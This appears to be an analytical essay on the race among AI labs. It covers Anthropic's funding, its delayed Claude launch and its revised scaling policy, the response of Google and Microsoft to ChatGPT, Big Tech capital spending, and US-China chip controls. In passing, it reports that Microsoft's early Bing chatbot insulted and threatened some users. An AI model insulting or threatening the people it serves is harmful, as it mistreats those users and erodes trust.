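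All of this comes from Anthropic or one of its investors, and the story benefits a company that markets itself as careful. Still, the delay appears to have hurt Anthropic a great deal, which makes it better evidence than anything in *Core views*. It counts against the idea that Anthropic was simply racing for customers.

*Core views* says Anthropic ended the delay and began deploying Claude once the gap between it and the best public systems had narrowed. So Anthropic was willing to join a race over chatbots that it had been unwilling to start. Abundant capital usually speeds up the race, but in this case it seems to have helped Anthropic be more patient. In the spring of 2022 the company had 40 staff, hundreds of millions of dollars and investors who weren't pressing for revenue. A lab with six months of cash left would have found it much harder to keep a finished product off the market.

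### How distrust keeps the race going

Tallinn's worry about proliferation is also the critics' main complaint. They argue that each new lab speeds up the others, as a fourth lab does in Gan's model. Anthropic's founders would probably have kept building large models at OpenAI if they had stayed, so their departure partly moved talent from one lab to another. But a separate company can raise its own money and win its own customers, and its releases can prompt rivals to respond. By 2023 Tallinn considered his plan a failure. He still thought Anthropic was the most safety-conscious lab he had seen, but he wasn't sure that it, or anyone, should be doing this work.

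Like OpenAI's founders in 2015, anyone starting a safety-focused lab has to weigh the chance that a safer lab wins against the risk that another competitor speeds up the race. Suppose two labs are racing, and a newcomer thinks each has a 60% chance of building AGI safely if it wins, but that its own chance would be 80%. If the newcomer enters and all three are equally likely to win, then by its own estimate the chance of a safe outcome rises from 60% to about 67%. Entering makes sense as long as the added competition lowers each lab's chance of building AGI safely by less than about seven percentage points.

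The result depends heavily on the newcomer's estimate of its own safety. If it is really no safer than the others, any extra haste makes the outcome worse. Yet every lab can make the same calculation with itself at 80% and its rivals at 60%, and they can't all be right. The argument also weakens as more labs join the race. With eight labs already racing, the same newcomer would raise the chance of a safe outcome by only about two percentage points, before counting any harm from the extra competition.

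The history so far looks much like this calculation repeated. Altman proposed OpenAI because he didn't want Google to get there first. Amodei and his colleagues didn't trust OpenAI's leaders. Musk, who had fallen out with both Google and OpenAI, started xAI in 2023. The reasoning didn't require any of them to want power or money, and each new lab gave the next founder another competitor to distrust. OpenAI had offered one way out by promising in its Charter to step aside for a safety-conscious project. Anthropic was founded to be such a project, but nothing suggests that OpenAI has ever considered stepping aside for it.

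This reasoning doesn't depend on the full winner-take-all belief. A lab that expected five companies to share the market for decades could still want one of them to be careful. The belief makes the argument much more urgent, though, because if the first AGI determines the whole outcome, a careful lab that comes second can't influence it.

### What the argument needs from investors

Frontier models are expensive, so a lab that must stay at the frontier must also keep raising money or earning it. Earning it means selling products that compete with other companies' products. By 2026 Anthropic had signed agreements with Amazon for up to five gigawatts of computing capacity and with Google and Broadcom for another five. It was also renting capacity from SpaceX, which, like Google, builds rival models.

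The claim that powerful AI is coming soon also depends partly on money. Anthropic based its forecast of a 1,000-fold increase in compute on trends in the cost of computing and in spending, so the forecast assumed that somebody would keep paying. *Core views* notes that training still cost far less than big scientific projects such as the Hubble Space Telescope, so there was plenty of room for growth, but investors had to agree to fund it.

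A capital shortage that affected only Anthropic would not weaken the argument for staying at the frontier, and would give the company a strong reason to take money from almost anyone. If every lab ran short, the frontier would advance more slowly, so a careful lab could keep up on a smaller budget and have longer to study each generation of models. Founders who sincerely held the argument ought to welcome a general shortage, or at least mind it less than their competitors would, while a company that mostly wanted to grow would want to avoid it.

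Anthropic has not had to decide whether to stay at the frontier without abundant capital, because it has raised money on steadily better terms. Amodei does seem to think about the risk of running short. He told Fortune that a business should care about "bringing in cash, not setting cash on fire", and asked whether a company could buy so many data centres that it took on too much debt. This is a cautious attitude for someone in a race, but it is compatible with trying to win, since a bankrupt company would lose.

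### The 2023 investor pitch

In April 2023, AIwire (2023) relayed a TechCrunch report on documents that Anthropic had prepared for investors. The company wanted to raise $300 million at a valuation of $4.1 billion, and planned to spend about $1 billion on a new model. It told investors that such models could begin to automate large parts of the economy, and that companies that trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles."

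This is about as clear a winner-take-all claim as any lab has made. It appears in a sales document, so perhaps the need for money produces the belief, or at least the talk of it, rather than the reverse. *Core views*, published a month before the report, makes no such claim. It emphasizes uncertainty and warns that competitive races could lead companies to deploy AI they can't trust. But Anthropic had reason to exaggerate the prize to investors and to play down its competitiveness to people who worried about AI safety, so neither document can be taken as the company's real opinion.

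Suppose AI will eventually earn $100 billion a year in profit and five equal labs are competing for it. If they split the market, each gets $20 billion. If one takes everything, each has a one-in-five chance of $100 billion, which is also $20 billion on average. The winner-take-all claim therefore makes a lab a more attractive investment only if the lab also persuades investors that it has a better chance than its rivals, or that a single winner could charge more than five competitors would. The claim also gives investors a reason to act early, because anyone who believes that 2025 and 2026 will decide the outcome can't wait until 2027 to see how things turn out.

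The wording is also ambiguous, since "anyone" might mean OpenAI and Google, or only newcomers who hadn't yet started. On the narrower reading, Anthropic could have planned to stay level with the leaders without passing them, which would be consistent with *Core views*.

So far the prediction hasn't held up well. In early 2025 Amodei described DeepSeek as a new competitor that could match the engineering of the American labs, and in 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close enough to provoke a response. But the pitch was about the cycles after 2026, so it may be too early to call it wrong.

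Several kinds of evidence could separate belief from salesmanship:

- **Private messages like Musk's emails about DeepMind.** The Anthropic founders' early work shows that they believed in scaling, which is a different claim.
- **Whether they repeat the claim when it hurts them.** Telling regulators that the leaders will soon be impossible to catch invites them to break up or take over the leaders. A salesman would keep that for investors.
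- **How they spend money that nobody is watching.** Amodei says Anthropic funded interpretability research for about four years before it had any commercial value, and published the results for rivals to use. Trout lists such spillovers among the reasons why AI companies spend too little on safety research. The spending is decent evidence that Anthropic cares about safety, but it doesn't show that the company expects a single winner.
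- **What they do when investors lose interest in AGI.** Someone who was only selling would find a new story, such as cheap software for offices.

On the available evidence, salesmanship explains the wording of Anthropic's pitch fairly well but explains the company's founding poorly. Founders who only wanted to get rich are unlikely to have kept Claude off the market in 2022.

The two explanations can both be true. Investors tend to back founders who describe an enormous prize with conviction. Founders who expect AI to be an ordinary, crowded business raise less and stop competing at the frontier. The leaders of the surviving labs would then be sincere, but their beliefs would be common at the top of the industry largely because investors had favored founders who held them.

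### Dropping the promise to pause

The original Responsible Scaling Policy included the strongest of the commitments that Anthropic had said it would make in *Core views*. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Oxford research centre GovAI, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if its models were about to reach a new level of danger before it had adequate safeguards. The promise didn't depend on what rivals did, although Anthropic had reserved the right to revise it if they failed to take similar precautions.

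Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of 24 February 2026 separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. The policy describes a collective action problem in which, if one developer paused while others pressed on, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace" and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. *Core views* makes the same argument, which the policy applies to Anthropic's own safety commitments.

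Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop training models, and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge*).

Anthropic also had other reasons for changing its policy. The old policy had left its highest safety levels largely undefined, and one company may be unable to provide some of the protections those levels would need. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, a research institute, which found that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible". A promise to pause until such security was possible might have meant pausing indefinitely. Anthropic says it could have defined the higher levels so loosely that it would always meet them, but chose to admit the problem instead. It kept its existing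 protections against chemical and biological weapons and added a requirement to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

The change is useful evidence because Anthropic made it before facing the situation it fears, in which a careful lab stops and reckless ones carry on. Anthropic says in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen". Its leaders had for years presented the promise as proof that they would resist market pressure, so the company accepted considerable embarrassment to give up a promise it expected to regret. It evidently expects competition to be strong enough to make a pause intolerable.

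Lack of money can't have been why Anthropic dropped the promise, because it closed a funding round that same month at a valuation of $380 billion. Investors may still have influenced the decision, since a lab that stops training disappoints the people who funded its growth, and Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that safety work can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities". Fear of reckless rivals and fear of losing customers would each have led to this decision. An appendix to the policy is slight evidence for the stated reason, because it commits Anthropic to stay in line with its recommendations for the industry whenever it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. A company that only wanted to protect its sales would have had no need to add this commitment, though the condition may never be met.

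The rest of the commitment is weaker than it sounds. Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, which relays TIME's report, says Anthropic will match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts, and will delay development only if it considers itself the leader of the race and thinks the risk of catastrophe is significant. Anthropic can also change these terms, and the July edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four revisions since February. Anthropic did delay some training for safety reasons later that summer, so the policy doesn't prevent restraint. But a rule that binds only the leader has little force when several labs are nearly tied, because each can honestly say it isn't clearly ahead.

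## ChatGPT and Google's response during a funding downturn, 2022–2023

Anthropic was still holding back Claude when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Investors had been pulling back from technology companies for most of that year, and Meta had just started mass layoffs. Over the next few months, AI developers competed much more intensely, while most start-ups found it harder to raise money. The period is therefore the best early test of whether labs would keep racing without abundant capital, although the companies that mattered most were never short of cash.

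### How scarce money became

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, began raising interest rates from near zero in March 2022 to bring down inflation. On 26 July 2023 it set its target at 5.25% to 5.5% (Federal Reserve, 2023). This was the 11th increase since March 2022 and took rates to their highest level in 22 years (Garfinkle, 2023).

Higher interest rates hurt companies whose profits are far in the future. If investors can safely earn 1% a year, a payment of $100 in ten years is worth about $91 today, but if they can earn 5%, it is worth about $61. A lab that expects to make its money after building AGI is asking investors to wait an unknown number of years, so it ought to be among the first to suffer.

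The Nasdaq, a share index dominated by technology companies, fell 33.1% in 2022, its largest annual fall since the 2008 financial crisis (Wang, Reuters, 2022). Venture funding fell 35%, from $681 billion in 2021 to $445 billion in 2022, according to Crunchbase figures in Tech Brew's *2022 saw a historic decline in VC funding* (2023). Quarterly funding fell from $163.1 billion at the start of 2022 to $77.2 billion at the end, according to Science & Enterprise. In November, when ChatGPT was released, start-ups raised 67% less than a year earlier (Beltran, 2023).

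Still, start-up funding in 2022 was low only compared with the extraordinary year of 2021. It was well above the $342 billion that investors put into start-ups in 2020 (Fortune, 2023).

The layoffs are also weaker evidence of scarcity than they seem. Meta announced more than 11,000 job cuts in November 2022 and another 10,000 in March 2023. Microsoft announced 10,000 on 18 January 2023, and Google announced 12,000 two days later. None of the three was running out of money, and they were mostly protecting their profits. In *Mark Zuckerberg's Message to Meta Employees*, Zuckerberg (2022) explained that he had expected the pandemic's surge in online commerce to last and had invested too much.

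### From ChatGPT to xAI

The main events happened within eight months:

| Date | Event | State of the markets |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | Venture funding is 67% lower than a year earlier |
| December 2022 | The New York Times reports a "code red" at Google | The Nasdaq is ending its worst year since 2008 |
| 23 January 2023 | Microsoft announces a multi-year investment in OpenAI, reportedly $10 billion | Technology shares have begun to recover |
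| 6–7 February | Google announces its chatbot Bard, and Microsoft adds a chatbot to its search engine Bing | Shares are recovering, but venture funding is not |
| 14 March | OpenAI releases GPT-4 | Silicon Valley Bank, which served many start-ups, failed four days earlier |
| 22 March | An open letter asks labs to pause | Shares are recovering, but venture funding is not |
| 20 April | Google merges Google Brain and DeepMind | Shares are recovering, but venture funding is not |
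| 24 May | The chip designer Nvidia forecasts sales more than 50% above analysts' expectations | Nvidia's shares jump 24% the next day |
| 12 July | Musk publicly launches xAI | AI shares are booming, but venture funding is still low |

ChatGPT's release and Google's code red came before any recovery in funding. The events up to and including the Google merger also came before Nvidia's forecast, which convinced many investors that AI spending would be enormous. Venture funding as a whole fell another 38% in 2023, to $285 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Startups suffer challenging year as funding plummets 38% in 2023* (2024).

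Despite the downturn, a few AI labs still raised large sums. OpenAI, Anthropic and a newer company, Inflection AI, raised $18 billion between them in 2023, according to PaySpace Magazine. Much of this came from cash-rich technology companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, so venture capital could run short without much effect on the leading labs.

Google's alarm can't have been a response to a boom in AI investment, because there wasn't one yet. It is much more likely that ChatGPT helped to start the boom.

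But an event that followed ChatGPT wasn't necessarily a response to it. Newspapers had reported in October 2022, before ChatGPT's release, that Microsoft and OpenAI were discussing a new investment, though ChatGPT's success may have made the deal larger or quicker. We also can't infer motives from the dates, since either fear of losing the race to AGI or fear of losing customers would have led a company to act quickly that winter.

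Musk's new lab shows how ambiguous the dates can be. He registered xAI in Nevada on 9 March. Two weeks later he signed the open letter, in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, asked all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading lab announced that it would stop. Musk gave up very little by signing, because xAI had no such system and could have used a pause to catch up.

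Musk had feared a Google victory since at least 2016, so that fear can't by itself explain why he started a lab in 2023. Wanting a share of a new market would also fit the timing, since by March 2023 ChatGPT had attracted an estimated 100 million users and OpenAI was selling subscriptions. Or perhaps ChatGPT persuaded Musk that AGI was closer than he had thought, which would have made his fear more urgent.

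### What Google was afraid of

The reports of the code red describe a threat to Google's search engine. SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI's chatbot* (2022) describes a worry that people might use ChatGPT instead. Search brought in about $162 billion of Alphabet's $283 billion revenue in 2022, according to its *Form 10-K For the Fiscal Year Ended December 31, 2023*. When Microsoft launched the new Bing, it told investors that each percentage point of the search advertising market was worth $2 billion a year in revenue.

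Google responded to ChatGPT by trying to release AI products. 9to5Google's *Google at 'code red' over ChatGPT as teams reassigned* cites a Times report that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had moved staff from several departments to work on AI products, aiming for a conference in May. Google also asked its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, for help (Tabahriti, *Google called on cofounders Larry Page and Sergey Brin in ChatGPT fightback*). The Decoder cites reports that Google planned more than 20 AI products for 2023 and wanted to add generative AI within months to every major service with over a billion users.

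The timing also suggests that Google was worried about its business. OpenAI had built ChatGPT from a model it finished training early in 2022, and Google already had its own chatbot, LaMDA, which it had chosen not to release. ChatGPT therefore taught Google's researchers little about how close anyone was to AGI, but it showed the company's managers that huge numbers of people wanted to use a chatbot. If fear of losing the race to AGI had been the main trigger, the alarm would probably have come in 2020, when OpenAI showed with GPT-3 how much a larger model could do.

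Google faced another threat in 2023, when Samsung was reportedly considering replacing it with Bing as the default search engine on Samsung devices. This put a contract worth about $3 billion a year at risk, and Fortune (2023) described a sense of panic inside Google. The contract was equal to less than 2% of Google's search revenue, but other phone makers might have followed Samsung.

This account depends on leaks. Nobody outside Google knows exactly who declared the code red or what it required. Pichai later said that he hadn't used the phrase, though he didn't deny that somebody had. The phrase also doesn't imply a race to AGI. Altman declared his own code red in December 2025, when Google's Gemini models were gaining on ChatGPT (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*).

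Both companies seem to have become less careful. The Times reported in January that Google was preparing to accept more risk in releasing AI and to speed up its internal reviews. Microsoft's new Bing chatbot insulted and threatened some early users, and within two weeks Microsoft had to limit the length of conversations. In March Microsoft revealed that the chatbot had been running on an early version of GPT-4, so the public was already using the model for some of the roughly six months that OpenAI spent testing it.

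The companies were racing, but probably not to AGI. Developers can evidently cut corners when competing over an ordinary product, so a lab that stopped believing in a winner-take-all race might still do so.

Of Google's actions in this period, the April merger best fits a concern with AGI. Google combined Google Brain and DeepMind as Google DeepMind and put Hassabis, who had founded DeepMind to build AGI, in charge. It could have asked Google Brain to build chatbots and left DeepMind to do long-term research. A more mundane explanation is that the two labs had been developing large language models separately, and Google wanted to stop duplicating that work because its supply of chips and researchers was limited.

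Hassabis may have had different reasons from Pichai for the merger. He had spent years trying to free DeepMind from Google's control, and the merger tied it more closely to Google's products. But it also gave him control of far more people and computing power, which was a good trade for someone who wanted to build AGI first.

### Spending before and after ChatGPT

If ChatGPT set off an all-out race, that race should have affected capital expenditure. The table gives purchases of property and equipment, mostly data centres, servers and offices, in billions of dollars. The figures come from Alphabet's annual report and Microsoft's and Meta's financial statements (Meta, 2023; Meta, 2024). Microsoft's financial year ends in June, so its 2023 column covers July 2022 to June 2023. The last column adds share buybacks and dividends. Totals may differ slightly because of rounding.

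| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | Operating cash flow, 2023 | Paid to shareholders, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 24.6 | 31.5 | 32.3 | 101.7 | 61.5 |
| Microsoft | 20.6 | 23.9 | 28.1 | 87.6 | 42.0 |
| Meta | 18.7 | 31.4 | 27.3 | 71.1 | 19.8 |
| Total | 64.0 | 86.8 | 87.6 | 260.4 | 123.3 |

The companies' combined spending rose 36% in 2022 while markets were falling, and almost all of that increase came before ChatGPT's release. In 2023, the first year of the chatbot race, their spending rose only 1%.

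The annual totals understate the response, because a company needs months to obtain chips and often years to build a data centre. Alphabet could also have moved money from offices to computers without changing its total, and it took $1.8 billion in charges for office space in 2023. Microsoft's quarterly statement put its capital spending at $9.9 billion between July and September 2023, up from $6.3 billion a year earlier. Alphabet reported $11.0 billion for the last three months of 2023, up from $7.6 billion. Google and Microsoft were clearly spending faster by the end of the year, but AI shares were also booming by then.

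All three companies could pay for their investment out of their own earnings, since capital expenditure took up about a third of their operating cash flow. They returned considerably more to shareholders than they invested. Microsoft spent $22 billion on buybacks in the year to June 2023, more than twice the reported size of its multi-year commitment to OpenAI.

Google's and Microsoft's buybacks are evidence against the view that fear of losing AGI already dominated these companies in 2023. A company convinced that the winner would take everything should have preferred more compute to buybacks. The best reply is that they couldn't have bought much more compute, because Nvidia's leading chips were hard to get by the middle of 2023 and new data centres weren't ready. But they could still have invested much more in start-ups, hired more researchers or ordered chips further ahead. They seem to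 have thought of AI as one very important business among several.

Microsoft's *Annual Report 2023* (2023) gives a commercial reason for investing in AI, namely that companies create the most value during big changes in technology. In the same passage, Microsoft promises to keep costs in line with revenue. The report is a public statement to shareholders, so it might play down any beliefs that are more dramatic, but it is consistent with what Microsoft did.

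### Meta's investors object

Meta provides the clearest evidence that capital markets can restrain a technology company's spending. On 26 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, Meta (2022) forecast capital expenditure of $34–39 billion for 2023 and attributed nearly all of the increase to AI capacity. Its revenue had just fallen 4%, and its quarterly free cash flow had dropped to $173 million from $9.5 billion a year earlier.

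Meta wanted most of this AI to choose which videos and adverts people saw. MBI Deep Dives' *Meta 3Q'22 Earnings Update* quotes Meta telling investors that an improvement to its recommendation models had raised watch time by 15%. Meta also said the returns from these investments would determine how much it spent on AI after 2023. Companies talk about ordinary investments this way, whereas a company in a winner-take-all race would have to commit itself before it could measure any returns.

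Meta's shares fell about 25% the next day, according to Got (2022), in *Meta stock plunges on disappointing Q3 results*. The company then cut its plan twice:

- **9 November 2022:** Meta lowered the top of the range to $37 billion, as SiliconANGLE (2022) reported. Zuckerberg told staff that he was reviewing infrastructure spending and that Meta could keep its advantage there "while spending less."
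- **1 February 2023:** Meta cut the range to $30–33 billion, cancelled several data centre projects and added $40 billion to its buyback plan. Its shares rose nearly 20% in after-hours trading, which CNN (2023) attributed partly to the lower spending forecast. They were up 24% the next day, as Fortune (2023) reported.

Meta spent $28.1 billion in 2023, including some lease payments. That was 12% less than in 2022 and $8.4 billion below the midpoint of its original plan.

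Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's votes, so shareholders couldn't have forced him to do this. But ignoring them could still be expensive. Meta paid its staff $12 billion in shares in 2022, and by late October its share price had fallen by more than 60% that year. When shares lose value, a company has to give employees more of them or risk losing people. Zuckerberg may also have agreed that Meta was wasting money.

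However, most of these investors were worried about virtual reality, not AI. *Investors punish Zuckerberg as costly metaverse pitch falls flat* (Mehta and Paul, 2022) described their frustration with Zuckerberg's huge bets on it. The investment firm Altimeter Capital, which owned about 0.1% of Meta, published a letter asking the company to cut capital expenditure by at least $5 billion a year. The same letter urged Meta to keep investing in AI, according to *Less metaverse and more layoffs* (Botros, 2022). Meta said its lower forecast reflected a cheaper data centre design that could handle both AI and other work, but it didn't disclose how much of the cut fell on AI.

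Meta also kept building language models. It released the first version of its LLaMA model to researchers in February 2023, the same month as the second cut. Meta could easily afford this because training costs were still small. The AI Index estimates that training GPT-4 cost $78 million, about 0.3% of Meta's capital expenditure for the year. An investor revolt could therefore cut billions from Meta's budget without affecting frontier training. A company that spent most of its budget on training runs would find it much harder to protect them from such a cut.

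Shareholders could also push companies to race harder. On 8 February 2023, Alphabet's shares fell about 8%, losing roughly $100 billion in market value, after people noticed a factual error in a promotion for Bard. Three months earlier, investors had sold Meta's shares because they thought it was spending too much, and they now sold Alphabet's because Google appeared to be falling behind.

### The money that came first

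The third explanation is that capital started the race before the downturn began. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI in 2019 and again by 2021, and OpenAI used Microsoft's cloud to train GPT-3.5, the family of models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, more than three months before ChatGPT came out. To build the models that alarmed Google, OpenAI thus relied largely on money and computing that Microsoft had committed while interest rates were near zero.

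This is compatible with the view that Google was defending its search revenue. Microsoft's money helps explain why ChatGPT existed, and Google's dependence on search explains why ChatGPT alarmed the company so much. Neither explanation requires anyone at Google or Microsoft to have believed that the first AGI would decide the world's future. That belief matters most for OpenAI, whose founders sought billions of dollars years before they had a product to sell.

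The order of events also weakens the test, since ChatGPT's release shows only that OpenAI had enough money left to launch it in November 2022. ChatGPT's success then made the company's finances more precarious, because OpenAI had to pay for the computing behind every free conversation. That December, Altman publicly wrote that the costs were "eye-watering".

Microsoft's terms were strict. According to press reports in January 2023, it would receive 75% of OpenAI's profits until it had earned back its investment. But OpenAI had no profits to give up, and the deal brought it far more computing than it could otherwise afford. An ordinary start-up growing as quickly might well have accepted similar terms, so the deal does not necessarily show that OpenAI was unusually determined to continue.

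Without Microsoft, OpenAI could have restricted free access, charged more or looked for another wealthy partner. Google's investment in Anthropic shows that large technology companies were willing to invest in AI labs even during the layoffs. A general shortage of money would have had to reduce those companies' earnings too, but their operating cash flow covered their capital expenditure every year from 2021 to 2023.

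## The race described as a contest between the United States and China, 2017–2026

On 7 October 2022, less than eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the US government restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, called the controls a landmark in relations between the two countries. By then, American officials had been describing AI as a contest with China for several years, mostly for military and economic reasons. The lab founders' belief that whoever builds AGI first will dominate everyone else became popular in Washington only later.

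### China's plan and the American response

In July 2017, China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a national AI plan to build a "first-mover advantage" and make China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030 (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017). The plan's targets are those of an industrial policy, although these aims sound like a winner-take-all belief. The core AI industry was supposed to exceed 1 trillion yuan by 2030. The council also wanted to use AI in hospitals, courts, factories and national defence, to help look after an ageing population, and to maintain "social stability".

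American technology and defence circles noticed immediately, according to Transformer's article on industry lobbying, *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. It cites a New Yorker report that in 2017 Altman warned US intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. In private emails that year, OpenAI's founders worried about Google and DeepMind as their rivals, which supports the official's conclusion.

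In 2018 Congress set up the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. In its final report, quoted in The Washington Times (2021), the commission urged that "we must win the AI competition" because it was intensifying the wider strategic competition with China. The commission asked for five times as much Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. Two months after the report, Schmidt was among Anthropic's first investors, so he had a financial interest in some of what he recommended.

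### Why the US restricted chips

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, initially worried about surveillance, automated disinformation, and rivals' control of supply chains and data (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the National Security Commission*, 2021). In September 2022 he announced a change of strategy. The US had tried to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but he said it now needed "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Special Competitive Studies*, 2022). He mentioned AI alongside microelectronics and quantum computing, gave similar importance to biotechnology and clean energy, and didn't mention AGI.

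Wanting the largest possible lead doesn't require a winner-take-all belief. If better chips steadily improve a country's weapons and intelligence, every extra year of lead is worth having. The official reason for the 2022 export controls was that China used such chips in military applications, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). The Pentagon had already learned how much AI depends on hardware from Project Maven, an early military AI programme. CSIS's *Blocking China's Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security* recounts that the department's existing computers were completely unsuited to the work.

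Tension over Taiwan, where most of the best AI chips are made, also affected the timing of the export controls. In August 2022, after Speaker of the House Nancy Pelosi visited the island, China held military exercises and fired missiles into the surrounding waters. A former official told The Wire China (*Walling Off China*, 2025) that the controls were already well under way and weren't a direct response, but that the exercises "clarified" the need to act quickly.

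Transformer argues that fear of China reaching AGI first was also part of the motive for the chip controls. It cites a WIRED report that traces the key work on them to a few people with links to CSET or the White House science office, including Jason Matheny, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan. Matheny had earlier researched existential risk at Oxford. Brookings' *Global China* (2022) lists Chhabra as the National Security Council's senior director for technology a week before the controls. Buchanan later said the administration had been thinking about AI policy before ChatGPT, and he immediately brought up the chip controls (The Cipher Brief, 2024).

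Sullivan gave a different account in a 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He said the original purpose was to avoid handing a serious competitor something it could use against the US, and that large language models later changed officials' thinking about which chips to cover. The 2022 documents support his account, but they would probably read much the same even if a few of the controls' drafters had privately worried about AGI, because a government notice about superintelligence would have sounded bizarre that autumn. Still, the evidence for such worry is mostly about where people used to work, and the military reasons were enough to justify the policy.

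### AGI becomes the prize

Transformer reports that after ChatGPT's release, the belief spread among American policymakers that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly, and would give whoever built it first a decisive strategic advantage. Programmable Mutter's *America's plan to control global AI*, written shortly after DeepSeek released V3, described belief in imminent AGI as quite widespread in the US national-security debate.

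Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for seeing AGI as a contest between the United States and China in his 2024 essay "Situational Awareness". He predicted that the Chinese Communist Party would recognise the importance of AGI and wrote that "the free world's very survival is at stake." He wanted the US to spend a trillion dollars on computing and electricity. Soon afterwards he started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion. He now profits if other people believe the essay, though the fund doesn't show that he was insincere, since a person who believed it would make the same investments.

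Later that year the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress to fund a Manhattan Project for AGI. Altman had made the same comparison in 2015. The advice was not binding, but an official body had now adopted the founders' idea almost unchanged.

The Trump administration continued to describe AI as a race but changed what winning meant. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by declaring that the US is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. The White House adviser Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction, and his colleague David Sacks said that winning means the world runs on American technology instead of China's. The resulting policies were lighter regulation, faster construction of data centres and more exports.

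In December 2025 Trump announced he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China, which Sullivan called "nuts". Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* makes the best case for the decision, arguing that strict controls give up the world's largest chip market, which is worthwhile if superintelligence is a few years away but may not be otherwise.

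Estimates by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, indicate how much was at stake. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a blog post, relays them:

| Situation | Compute the US would add in 2026, relative to China |
|---|---|
| Export controls with no smuggling | 31 times as much |
| Export controls with smuggling at its usual rate | 10 times as much |
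| Large sales of advanced American chips to China | About twice as much |

A government that expected the first AGI to decide everything would be unlikely to risk so much of its lead to sell chips. The H200 decision is therefore better evidence of the administration's beliefs than the first line of the Action Plan, and it suggests that the people who made it didn't expect AGI soon. Sacks would reply that it's safer for Chinese AI to run on American chips than to push China into making its own. That reply makes sense if the contest will last for decades, but much less sense if it ends in 2028.

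### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic thinks the next two years could be decisive. In *2028*, published in May 2026, it argues that the US and its allies could "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months. To secure that lead, it wants the US government to stop chip smuggling, prevent Chinese companies from renting restricted chips in other countries' data centres, and punish large-scale distillation of American models. In its first scenario, the US does all this, and China has to wait until 2029 or 2030 for abilities that American models gain in 2028. In its second, the US does little, and Chinese models are only a few months behind.

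Anthropic objects to the word "race" because it implies a finish line after which one side has won for good. A contest without a finish line isn't a race by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's definition. But Anthropic still makes most of the winner-take-all argument when it argues that more compute leads to better algorithms, that models will increasingly help to build their successors, and that the result is a "durable lead".

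Amodei used to be much more worried about this contest. In 2017 he warned that a race between the US and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes", according to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. In 2025 he told ChinaTalk that he was still concerned about racing, and that export controls were the best way he could see to reduce the danger. Controls widen the US lead without requiring American labs to go faster, and if the US were two years ahead, it might spend six months of that lead making its own systems safe.

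This works only if the American labs spend the six months on safety. Each has American rivals much less than two years behind it, so a lab that stopped alone would lose its place to one of them. A law could make them all stop together, but opponents of such laws say that China would then overtake the US. Amodei told ChinaTalk that this argument is "absolutely correct", which is why he wants the US to have a lead first. So far, a lead over China has mostly given American labs more room to compete with each other.

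### Who benefits from the China argument

Transformer's main claim is that companies have used the rivalry with China to get things they wanted anyway. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that America must win the AI war. Scale had received a $249 million defence deal in 2022. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website which warned that a proposed Californian law on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Action Plan, and used the rivalry to argue for looser copyright rules and more data centres.

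The article also criticises people who sincerely worry about AGI. It names Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which funded CSET and RAND, as one of the groups that seem to have shaped Biden's policy. The article discloses that Open Philanthropy is also Transformer's main funder, which makes the criticism somewhat more credible because the author had a reason to leave it out.

Lobbying explains some of these policies better than others. The companies disagreed about chip controls. Nvidia lobbied hard against the controls, which reduced its sales, and a trade group representing Amazon, Meta and Microsoft opposed making them stricter. Anthropic wanted stricter controls, which would also hold back competitors such as DeepSeek and Moonshot. Yet in September 2025 Anthropic also stopped serving companies majority-owned by Chinese firms, wherever they operate. Giving up paying customers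 is better evidence of sincerity than a policy paper, though Anthropic may have lost little revenue.

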